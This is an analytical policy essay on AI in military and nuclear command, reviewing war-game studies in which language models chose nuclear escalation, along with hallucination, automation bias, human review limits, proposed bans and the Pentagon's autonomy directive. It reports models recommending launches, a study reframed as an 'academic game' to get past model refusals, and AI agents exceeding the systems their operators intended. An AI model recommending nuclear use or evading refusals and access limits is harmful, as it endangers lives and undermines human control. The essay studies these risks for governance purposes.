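*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduces the game to one decision. A model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a contest with Beta. Launching wins immediately, and Beta cannot retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expect to win and did not mention civilians. He tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. He presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike.

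*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half the scenarios dealt with escalation, and the rest with the spread and control of nuclear weapons. The team cast real states as the decision-makers and asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

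| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis with no deadline | Used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Used nuclear weapons in all of its games |
| Touchent | One final move, with a launch certain to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Expert-written crises with five options | Threat or use in 8–23% of answers (range for all eight models) |

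The measures differ because the last row consists mostly of threats. GLM, the model with the highest rate, threatened nuclear force in 22 percent of its answers and used it in only about 1 percent. Even so, the same model can look cautious or reckless depending on the researcher's rules. Nobody can treat a percentage from one of these games as the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

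The researchers don't claim that their experiments are realistic. Payne says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses the models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise disclaims any direct match between a model's behaviour and that of people or states. In a real headquarters, a model is more likely to summarise reports or draft options than to choose between war and peace. These experiments hardly test that role, although a biased summary could affect a decision as much as a bad recommendation.

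Rivera and colleagues reasonably reply that military users will also give a model goals and a history of the conflict, so its behaviour under such instructions is relevant. A game can also disprove a claim of reliability, even if it cannot show how often a model would fail in practice. If a supplier says that a model is generally cautious about nuclear weapons, one experiment in which a deadline removes that caution refutes the claim. Good behaviour in a game doesn't prove that a model is reliable, because it may depend on some feature that a real crisis lacks.

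Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an opinion piece for an American arms control group, recommends treating studies of nuclear launches by AI with "both skepticism and concern". That seems right if readers are sceptical of the headline launch rates and concerned about how easily those rates change.

### Different answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues measured this instability by putting each escalation question to a model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from a setting the researchers chose, which allows a model to vary its answers, and some may come from the order of the options. But an officer who asks once sees a single confident answer and cannot tell that a second attempt might produce a different one.

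The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since states have different forces and doctrines. The review *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of seven models on 400 scenarios, in which models were most aggressive in roles that included the United States. An assessor can't assume that a bias found in one set of tests will appear in another.

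In Touchent's clearest results, some models launched less often in Japanese than in English. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When Alpha was certain to win without launching, the rates were 40 percent and zero. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese in that second scenario, but five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

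To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha certain to win anyway, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. A poor translation cannot explain that gap, because the prompt was in English both times. Telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English also raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, although asking a model to think carefully sounds like a precaution.

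In a multinational headquarters, two allied officers could describe the same crisis to the same model in their own languages and receive different advice, even if no one had done anything wrong.

### Invented facts and untested conditions

Language models also make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When the questions concerned things that do not exist, some models made up answers up to 94 percent of the time. The second test closely resembles intelligence work, where an analyst may ask about a unit or facility that does not exist.

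These figures are not error rates for targeting. The benchmark dates from 2025, its questions are not about military matters, and a model that can consult a file of reports may invent less than one that answers from memory. Kane and Chaudhry give no equivalent figure for Maven. Still, the wide range shows that a good result on one task does little to predict the result on the next.

Hallucination is a particular problem in a targeting system because an invented location comes with coordinates as precise as those of a real one. Anyone checking the location has to go back to the original image or report, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

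Errors also increase when conditions differ from those in which engineers trained or tested a system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness. One of its examples is a targeting model that learns from images of forests and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, engineers train a model on images from many climates but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment improves the European results but can make the model worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, because nobody tests it there.

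Lushenko teaches at the US Army War College, but the article is an argument and contains no measurements. Most of its examples concern systems that recognise targets, where a change of terrain is easy to describe. The relevant conditions are harder to list in advance for a general model that gives strategic advice. Payne measured the effect of one such condition, a deadline. An assessor who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have found it cautious, and might not have thought to add a time limit even if worried about unfamiliar conditions.

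### Deference to the machine

The usual protection against all these errors is a person who checks the output. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, weakens that protection. Kane and Chaudhry think language models worsen this bias by writing fluently and supplying exact coordinates and rankings. They also describe the opposite danger, in which operators who have learned not to trust a system bypass it.

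People discuss automation bias in soldiers who use language models more confidently than the evidence supports. Kane and Chaudhry call the bias well documented in research on people working with machines, and Getto says much the same, but neither gives a rate for soldiers working with a language model. The war games can't provide one because they test models acting in place of people, rather than people who receive a model's advice.

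Lamparth's game offers some evidence on an obvious remedy for automation bias, telling people how reliable a machine is. The researchers told some teams of military experts that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that its accuracy was low. This made no statistically significant difference to the rules of engagement that the experts recommended. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the experts were judging a weapon, not acting on a chatbot's suggestion.

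Researchers could easily design a better experiment. They could give officers AI recommendations that include planted errors, vary the time allowed, and count how many errors the officers approve. A second group would work from the same intelligence without the AI. This would measure the share of wrong recommendations that people catch, which is the most important number for any rule requiring human approval.

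### What human review can catch

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign. A single reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each target. Twenty reviewers would have about 29 minutes per target if they all worked around the clock, or about 14 minutes if each worked a 12-hour shift.

Getto says that an operator who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping". That is hard to dispute if one person approves them all, but if 20 people share the work, it depends on what each can check in half an hour per recommendation and on whether other analysts had vetted some of the targets before the war.

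The number of wrong targets that get through is

wrong targets remaining = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number of targets proposed, *e* is the share that are wrong and *d* is the share of wrong targets that reviewers detect. The rates in the next table are illustrative. They do not come from Iran or from any other war.

| Error rate | Wrong targets among 1,000 | Remaining if reviewers detect 50% | Remaining if they detect 80% | Remaining if they detect 95% |
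|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

If 5 percent of targets were wrong and reviewers caught 80 percent of those errors, commanders would strike ten wrong targets on the first day. If reviewers rushed and caught 50 percent of errors instead of 95 percent, ten times as many would get through, even with a person approving every strike.

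Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person can notice different things. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 percent of wrong targets would together miss 4 percent, or two out of 50. If both look at the same misleading image on the same screen, they will tend to make the same mistake and could still miss close to ten.

The formula leaves out valid targets that reviewers reject by mistake, and it treats all errors as equal, whether the wrong target is an empty warehouse or a full school. Getto suggests that a strike on a school in Iran, which killed more than 170 people, may illustrate the danger, but he presents no evidence that AI selected the building.

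### Could AI make the use of force less harmful?

Supporters of military AI argue, plausibly, that a model can read far more material than a staff officer and doesn't get tired or frightened. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* lists producing ideas without human bias or emotion as an advantage, but adds that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight and empathy.

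The experiments offer some support for the view that designers can make models more restrained. In Rivera's study, the trained version of GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks, while the version without that training launched them repeatedly. Touchent's results show that even the language of reasoning can reduce launches sharply. He also found that, in the scenario where launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 English runs when it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of 17 when it didn't. He chose the list of words after reading the answers and doesn't claim that the words caused the restraint, but designers could test whether they do.

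Models might also help slow a crisis by pointing out a misunderstanding. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, then chose to de-escalate. In another, its reasoning described a dangerous spiral, but it escalated anyway. The analysis was useful in both cases, which suggests a model could be worth consulting about a plan's risks even if nobody should let it choose the plan.

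Lamparth and colleagues see a similar opportunity in war gaming. Human games are expensive and infrequent, but models could play thousands, letting governments try more ways to deter an enemy and avoid accidental escalation. This is a good argument for using models to widen the range of options, but their own results weaken it. If a simulated team of pacifists and a simulated team of sociopaths make the same choices, a thousand simulated games may contain less variety than a few dozen with people.

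A lack of emotion is not clearly an advantage either. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they feel no horror at them. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which war games with heavy computer automation led to more nuclear use. The researcher suspected that the moral and human costs were not sufficiently factored into the automation.

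The claim that AI reduces civilian harm has the weakest support, since none of these studies measures it. Getto, though a critic, accepts that AI has proved effective in combat in Ukraine, but a more effective attack does not necessarily kill fewer civilians. Testing the claim would require comparing similar strikes with and without AI, using independent counts of the dead. The test would also have to measure total harm, not just harm per strike. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

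Commanders could instead use the time AI saves to check targets. At 100 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have nearly five hours for each target.

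## Which uses should be banned outright?

A licence accepts that a system will sometimes fail. If a targeting model proposes the wrong building and its reviewers miss the mistake, people die, but the damage ends at that building and the government can suspend the licence before the next strike. Banning a use whatever the test results show needs a stronger reason than the chance of a terrible mistake. A reasonable test has three conditions:

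1. The worst outcome is catastrophic and irreversible.
2. Nobody would have time to correct an error before it led to that outcome.
3. No feasible amount of testing could show that the risk is low enough.

A use has to meet all three. Engineers who design nuclear warheads work on the most destructive weapons, but they have months or years to check their software's output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI to be very useful in that work at little risk. A drone that finishes its attack after losing contact with its operator leaves no time for correction, but a single drone cannot cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.

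Nuclear command meets the third condition partly because of its size. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole system would behave in a real crisis. Some failures are also so rare that testers would have to wait decades to see one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) lists six features that make a nuclear use of AI less risky: low stakes, a commercial equivalent, time for people to review the output, a clear right answer to check it against, the ability to carry on without the AI, and a safeguard against the worst failure. He doesn't combine them into a score, but the more of them a use has, the more sensible he considers it. That works well for sorting licences, but under the three-part test, having a commercial equivalent would not exempt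 a use from a ban if it left no time to prevent a nuclear war.

### Launching a weapon and choosing its target

The narrowest nuclear rule is that AI may not launch a weapon. In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers and nuclear specialists, met near Rome. In the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, they insisted that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over that decision in 2024.

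Automated launch clearly meets all three conditions. The rule would forbid a machine that retaliated by itself, but it might have permitted Perimeter, the Soviet Union's actual "dead hand". According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), Perimeter would have bypassed the normal layers of command and passed authority to the officer on duty, who would still have made the final decision.

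AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that banning AI from making the launch decision addresses an imaginary danger. It holds that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide. Lin also says that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer that decision. If they are right, the ban has no downside, and it would still bind a later government that changed its mind. The larger weakness is that the ban does not limit AI's influence on everything that happens before the decision.

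A second rule would stop AI from selecting nuclear targets. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes this in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He would bar AI-assisted software from choosing the targets in nuclear war plans. He would also bar it from "adaptive" targeting once a nuclear war has begun, when a president might have minutes to choose from an algorithm's list of countermoves.

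Lin would treat those two parts differently. Staff who prepare a war plan in peacetime can examine each target that the software suggests, so he considers selecting targets in advance less risky than selecting them in real time. The three-part test supports this distinction. Adaptive targeting leaves no time to correct an error and no realistic way to test for one, which makes it a candidate for a ban. Peacetime selection could be a licensed use if planners do check every target, though a bad choice might remain in the plan for years.

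Neither half of Kimball's rule would prevent a war started by a false warning. A president who believed missiles were coming could order a preplanned strike, on targets people had carefully chosen, against a country that had not attacked.

### Judging whether an attack is under way

A third rule would stop AI from judging whether an attack is under way. It has less support than the first two. Kimball would let algorithms assist early warning, provided they had no physical connection to launch authority. Shanahan goes further on language models, which he calls "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests that nuclear-armed states themselves identify the systems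 where AI worries them most and draw a red line for each.

A simple calculation shows why this rule matters. Any warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *s* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of peaceful days on which it raises a false alarm. Then, by Bayes' rule,

chance that an alarm is real = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

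Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. Over ten million days, there would be about ten attacks, nearly all of which it would catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of alarms would be real, even though the detector would raise a false alarm only about once in 27 years.

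| Chance of an attack that day | Rate of false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |

The first three rows are a good argument for better software. If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 to 50 percent. But half the alarms would still be false, and the system would raise a false alarm only once in about 2,700 years, so the people using it would have no experience of it being wrong and every reason to believe it. Nor could anyone confirm the false alarm rate by watching the system.

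The detector is no better in the last row than in the first. The alarm is more believable only because an attack was already judged more likely, based on politics and intelligence. That estimate is also the least certain number in the calculation. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the American warning system, points out that there may be too little evidence to estimate such probabilities precisely. If one model exaggerates the danger when summarising political intelligence, and another falsely reports incoming missiles, the two errors multiply.

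With the first row's figures, if a second detector with the same error rates also sounded an alarm that day, the probability that an attack was real would rise from 1 to 99 percent. This holds only if the two detectors fail for unrelated reasons. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one verdict could remove that independence.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension at the time. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise, so Petrov had some reason to think an attack more likely than usual.

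Petrov decided that the alarm was false, for reasons given in Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He expected a real American attack to involve enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, so five made no sense, and he doubted the satellite technology. Ground radar, which was more reliable but would have detected missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that the satellites had registered sunlight passing through clouds as missiles, and credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war.

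That may be an overstatement. Petrov's job was to report warnings to his superiors, who would have decided what to do, and specialists dispute whether Soviet leaders planned to fire before an enemy warhead had landed. His reasoning is still useful evidence. Most of it relied on information from outside the detector, including his ideas about how an enemy would behave and his knowledge of the equipment.

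Lin describes an American case from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. A realistic training tape reproduces the data that a real attack would generate, so Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack. A system or person had to look beyond that data to find the mistake.

Even if general AI is better suited to this than older software, its designers would have to show that it would respond correctly to the next unfamiliar error, and there are too few real alarms to test it on. A language model could read the exercise schedule, know that a first strike with five missiles is unlikely and recommend waiting for radar. It might well have done so in 1983. But Petrov could explain his doubts to a superior, whereas people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Podvig (2023)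 argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that they therefore cannot be certain that its assessment is right.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Governments usually answer these concerns by promising to keep a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that this role historically included verifying and analysing the information that nuclear command systems provided and dealing with technical problems, as well as approving a launch.

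Lin imagines a chain without those people. AI processes the data from satellites and radars, assesses it and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. A human still makes the decision, so the arrangement technically keeps the promise. But all the leader's information comes from the AI, so the leader has nothing to check the recommendation against. Lin also notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" in existing promises includes assessing warning data.

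Part of this problem is older than AI. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's observation that the American warning system reduces the decision-maker's role to endorsing what the sensors report. Human supervision also doesn't guarantee that errors will be corrected. Chatham House notes that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising them.

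These cases support a ban on letting AI be the only or final judge of whether an attack is under way. The ban needn't cover all machine learning in radars. Software that filters noise from one sensor could qualify for a licence if trained analysts could see the original data, a second sensor used separate software, and the analysts had the authority to call an alarm false, as Petrov did. These rules would still allow AI to influence the choice of a response once leaders had correctly concluded that an attack was real.

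### Advising on nuclear use

The broadest rule would bar AI from advising on nuclear use at all, including a chatbot that drafts options for a president and a model that predicts how an enemy would react to a limited strike. The war games with language models give some support for this rule, especially the finding that models often gave conflicting answers when asked the same escalation question repeatedly.

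Few people propose the rule explicitly. The Rome assembly came closest by asking for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The phrase could cover AI that gives advice, but "reckless" lets each government call its own integration careful. In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Clarke (2026) reports a similar criticism from Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who said the declaration's value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

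Shanahan would at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which is less than a ban. He worries most about systems outside nuclear command, because decision-makers may not know that AI has affected their understanding of events. A ban on nuclear advice would not cover an analyst who used a model during a conventional war and never asked it about nuclear weapons.

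The test's conditions suggest one rule for a nuclear crisis and another for peacetime. In a suspected nuclear attack, a leader has minutes to act and cannot investigate where a recommendation came from, so a state should ban general models from recommending a nuclear response or ranking the options. In peacetime, staff can use a model to look for weaknesses in a plan and spend weeks checking what it finds. Requiring them to disclose the model's use would help people recognise that material if it resurfaced in a crisis. It is harder to decide which rule should apply in a conventional war that gradually becomes more dangerous over several weeks. A government could apply the stricter rule whenever it raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, but officers would then have to stop using a tool just as their workload grew.

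### The case for AI in nuclear command

Military leaders have a serious argument for using more AI. A modern warning system produces more data than people can read in the time available, and any time that software saves could give a leader longer to think, telephone a rival or wait for radar. Gen Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. His successor, Richard Correll, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

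Better software could also make the system safer. Shanahan, who is generally cautious, accepts that AI might improve early warning, help verify arms control and make warheads more secure. Lin adds that it could resolve conflicting signals and predict when parts will fail. AI could also strengthen human control over the weapons. The Pentagon continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, and AI could flag items for a human investigator or help confirm the identity of people entering restricted areas. Most of these uses don't meet every condition of the test for a ban, because people have time to check the results.

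AI is also hard to exclude from forces that are modernising. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its sensors and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace included integrating nuclear command as one of its five lines of effort. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes AI as central to the part of that strategy for making sense of data. Lin points out that nuclear staff almost certainly use word processors that complete their sentences, a trivial form of AI that nobody objects to. A ban on "AI in NC3" would therefore be too broad and hard to apply, which is a reason to write prohibitions for particular functions.

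It is unclear how much AI is already in NC3 systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command. Correll's statement doesn't settle the question, because Strategic Command does more than run NC3 and he did not list the systems.

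The most radical argument is for automating retaliation. Leaders who fear that an attack could kill them and cut their communications may feel pressure to launch early. If their forces were certain to retaliate anyway, they could wait. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued for an automated American response system. They said that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving a president too little time to decide.

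Automation might also make a threat more believable. Horowitz and colleagues explain that a state could commit itself by announcing that an attack on its homeland defences would automatically trigger nuclear escalation. In *Out of the Loop Again*, a study of how audiences perceive such threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) expected people to find automated threats more credible and to be more willing to back down. They also expected people to see a greater risk of nuclear accidents and to support military spending more.

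The argument about retaliation is incomplete, because the machine must first detect an attack correctly. A system that fires when communications fail and sensors report explosions could also fire after an earthquake or a cyber attack, and no peacetime test could rule that out. Submarines already provide retaliation that an enemy cannot easily prevent, and people still make the decision. If AI made submarines easy to find, the case for automation would be stronger, but so would the case for other protections, such as more mobile command posts and backup communications.

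The argument about decision time is better, but it assumes that commanders will give the time saved to the leader, when they could instead use it to respond faster. Ending launch on warning would gain time more reliably. Under that policy, a country fires its missiles before enemy warheads can arrive and destroy them. Marsh's thesis on the American missile-warning system, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under a policy of launching only under attack. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning. The Rome assembly asked states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning.

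### Firebreaks

The Rome assembly also asked nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which look for ways a person or an AI system could take control of nuclear forces or manipulate them. In a speech two days before the assembly issued its declaration, Kimball had proposed automated "firebreaks", barriers in a command system that block any step towards nuclear use or escalation unless a human approves it. His clearest example is a physical gap between warning algorithms and launch authority, so that a faulty output could not start a launch.

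The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working together to develop such measures. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to list specific policy options, test them in tabletop exercises for the American system, and then ask specialists on other nuclear forces whether the policies would work elsewhere.

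Unlike a written ban, a firebreak works even if nobody remembers the rule during a crisis, and it cannot start a war because it can only block orders. Armed forces may still resist it, since a faulty barrier could block an order that a president really had given. The physical gap also enforces only the narrowest rule. A false warning can still lead to an attack if an officer repeats the machine's conclusion in a briefing and a leader then gives a valid order. Preventing this would require a different kind of barrier, such as one that keeps the system from labeling an attack "confirmed" until separate teams have examined data from separate sensors.

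### Cyber attacks, biological weapons and swarms

Strategic cyber attacks, which aim to disable a rival's essential systems, meet the test in some cases. An attack on a power grid does not always have a catastrophic and irreversible outcome, because engineers can usually restore the grid, although people may die before they do. Attacks on the networks that support nuclear forces are a stronger case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could disable command systems quickly enough to threaten a country's ability to retaliate. Lin gives the example of an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the other side could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one, even though the attacker used no AI in its own nuclear command.

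Such an attack could spread within seconds, and no one can rehearse it on the enemy's real network or test how frightened leaders would interpret it. A state therefore has good reason to forbid AI from starting or widening an attack on nuclear command or early-warning systems. But those systems are hard to identify. Kimball warns that states are combining conventional and nuclear command networks, so an intruder might enter one while aiming for the other. An effective ban would also have to cover attack software that chooses its own new targets, since its operators couldn't promise to keep it out of nuclear networks. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed that AI agents can go beyond the systems their operators meant them to reach.

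Biological weapons easily meet the first condition, since an infectious agent could spread worldwide and nobody could recall it. But there is no use to license, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop or stockpile them, whether or not AI is involved. A state could usefully make clear that its military laboratories may not use general AI to design or release a harmful agent, even in the name of defence. Most of the remaining danger comes from people who would ignore any military rule, so reducing it is a job for developers and civilian regulators.

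Large swarms of drones that attack people are the hardest case because the outcome depends on the swarm's size. An error in a swarm of ten might kill ten people, but the same error in a swarm of 10,000 could make every drone treat civilians as soldiers and kill thousands before anyone understood what was happening. Nobody can test a swarm of that size against real crowds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that modern AI makes weapons harder to validate in peacetime than before, and they include swarms without adequate testing or safeguards among the risks for escalation.

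A ban could apply to drone swarms that choose human targets themselves and are large enough that one shared error could cause mass casualties. A smaller swarm that attacks vehicles inside a defined area for 20 minutes and can be recalled could be eligible for a licence. Su and colleagues describe growing support at the United Nations for a similar division, with a complete ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Any limit on the number of drones would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would have to count all the drones under the same software because a commander could launch several permitted swarms together.

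The test does not cover AI that could reliably find submarines or mobile missile launchers. Such AI would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, and Shanahan thinks this could encourage either side to strike first in a crisis. Neither testing nor human review would reduce this danger, because it would come from software that worked perfectly. A state might give up the capability if its rival did too, but Lin doubts that they could reach an acceptable agreement, since neither could verify what the other's computers were doing.

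## What do existing rules permit, review and forbid?

No country is known to issue its armed forces full licenses for general AI, meaning permissions that expire and can be withdrawn. Several countries have rules that serve some of the same purposes, and the American ones are the most detailed. A Pentagon directive requires two rounds of senior review for some autonomous weapons. Until June 2026, a White House framework also banned some uses of AI and allowed others on conditions. Congress has spent much of 2026 deciding whether to write similar rules into law.

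### Two reviews for an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines for making failures rarer and less harmful. It does not ban any type of weapon. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean that a person decides when, where and why to switch a weapon on.

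Two definitions determine which weapons need the extra reviews. An autonomous weapon system needs no further intervention by an operator once activated. This includes a weapon that an operator watches and can override, because it would still attack if the operator did nothing. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself towards a ship that a sailor picked on a screen is semi-autonomous. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), used the term "human operator". The 2023 text dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same.

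Suppose a company proposes a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it recognises. Three officials have to approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that

- the design lets commanders exercise judgment over the use of force;
- the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions;
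- safety features and protection against tampering reduce the risk of losing control;
- there is a plan for testing the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The drone goes through a second review before troops receive it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research chief, and the officials look at test results instead of plans. They also check the training, the operators' controls, and whether someone can switch off a drone that behaves unexpectedly. A full legal review must be complete. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 update created a working group to help with these reviews.

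If the drone's software later changes, for instance through machine learning, testers have to confirm that it still has its safety features. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets have changed substantially. Approval has no expiry date, so a weapon that stays the same while the enemy learns to deceive it could remain approved indefinitely.

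### Exemptions and waivers

Many weapons are exempt from the senior reviews and go through the ordinary approval process. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt as long as they don't choose new targets when they lose contact with the operator. Supervised systems are exempt if they defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The 2023 text extended this defensive exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. Jammers and other autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

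These exemptions make sense in principle because a ship's gun may have only seconds to hit a missile, and its range and type of target usually limit the harm from a mistake. But the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were defensive systems under human supervision, so the exempt group includes weapons with a record of deadly errors.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that autonomously attacks an enemy's early-warning network would therefore not need the two senior reviews, although such an attack could contribute to a nuclear war.

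The deputy secretary of defence can also waive one or both senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, as the military news site SOFREP points out. The legal review still applies. A waiver is most likely during a war, when testers have the least time and a new weapon is likely to be used immediately.

The Pentagon doesn't publish its approvals, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are in practice. Congress has asked for annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

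### Why targeting software falls outside the directive

Maven proposes and ranks targets, and a person orders the strike. Under the directive's definitions, the operator has selected the target even if they only clicked on the software's first suggestion. The missile used in the strike counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from senior review, and Maven does not count as a weapon system.

As a result, a drone that can attack only tanks, inside a small area, for 20 minutes would need two rounds of approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. A language model that proposes 1,000 targets a day across a whole country would need neither, provided a person approved each one. Yet the model could do much more damage, because it could repeat one mistake across many targets.

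As SOFREP notes, the 2023 version of the directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles apply to AI inside weapons, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far when it states that the directive does not cover the use of AI. The article is right that the directive lacks specific protocols for testing AI. For example, the directive has no instructions for measuring how often a language model gives a different answer to the same question.

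CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by changing what counts as a weapon. It would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, because the drone only delivers the force that the software directs. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions.

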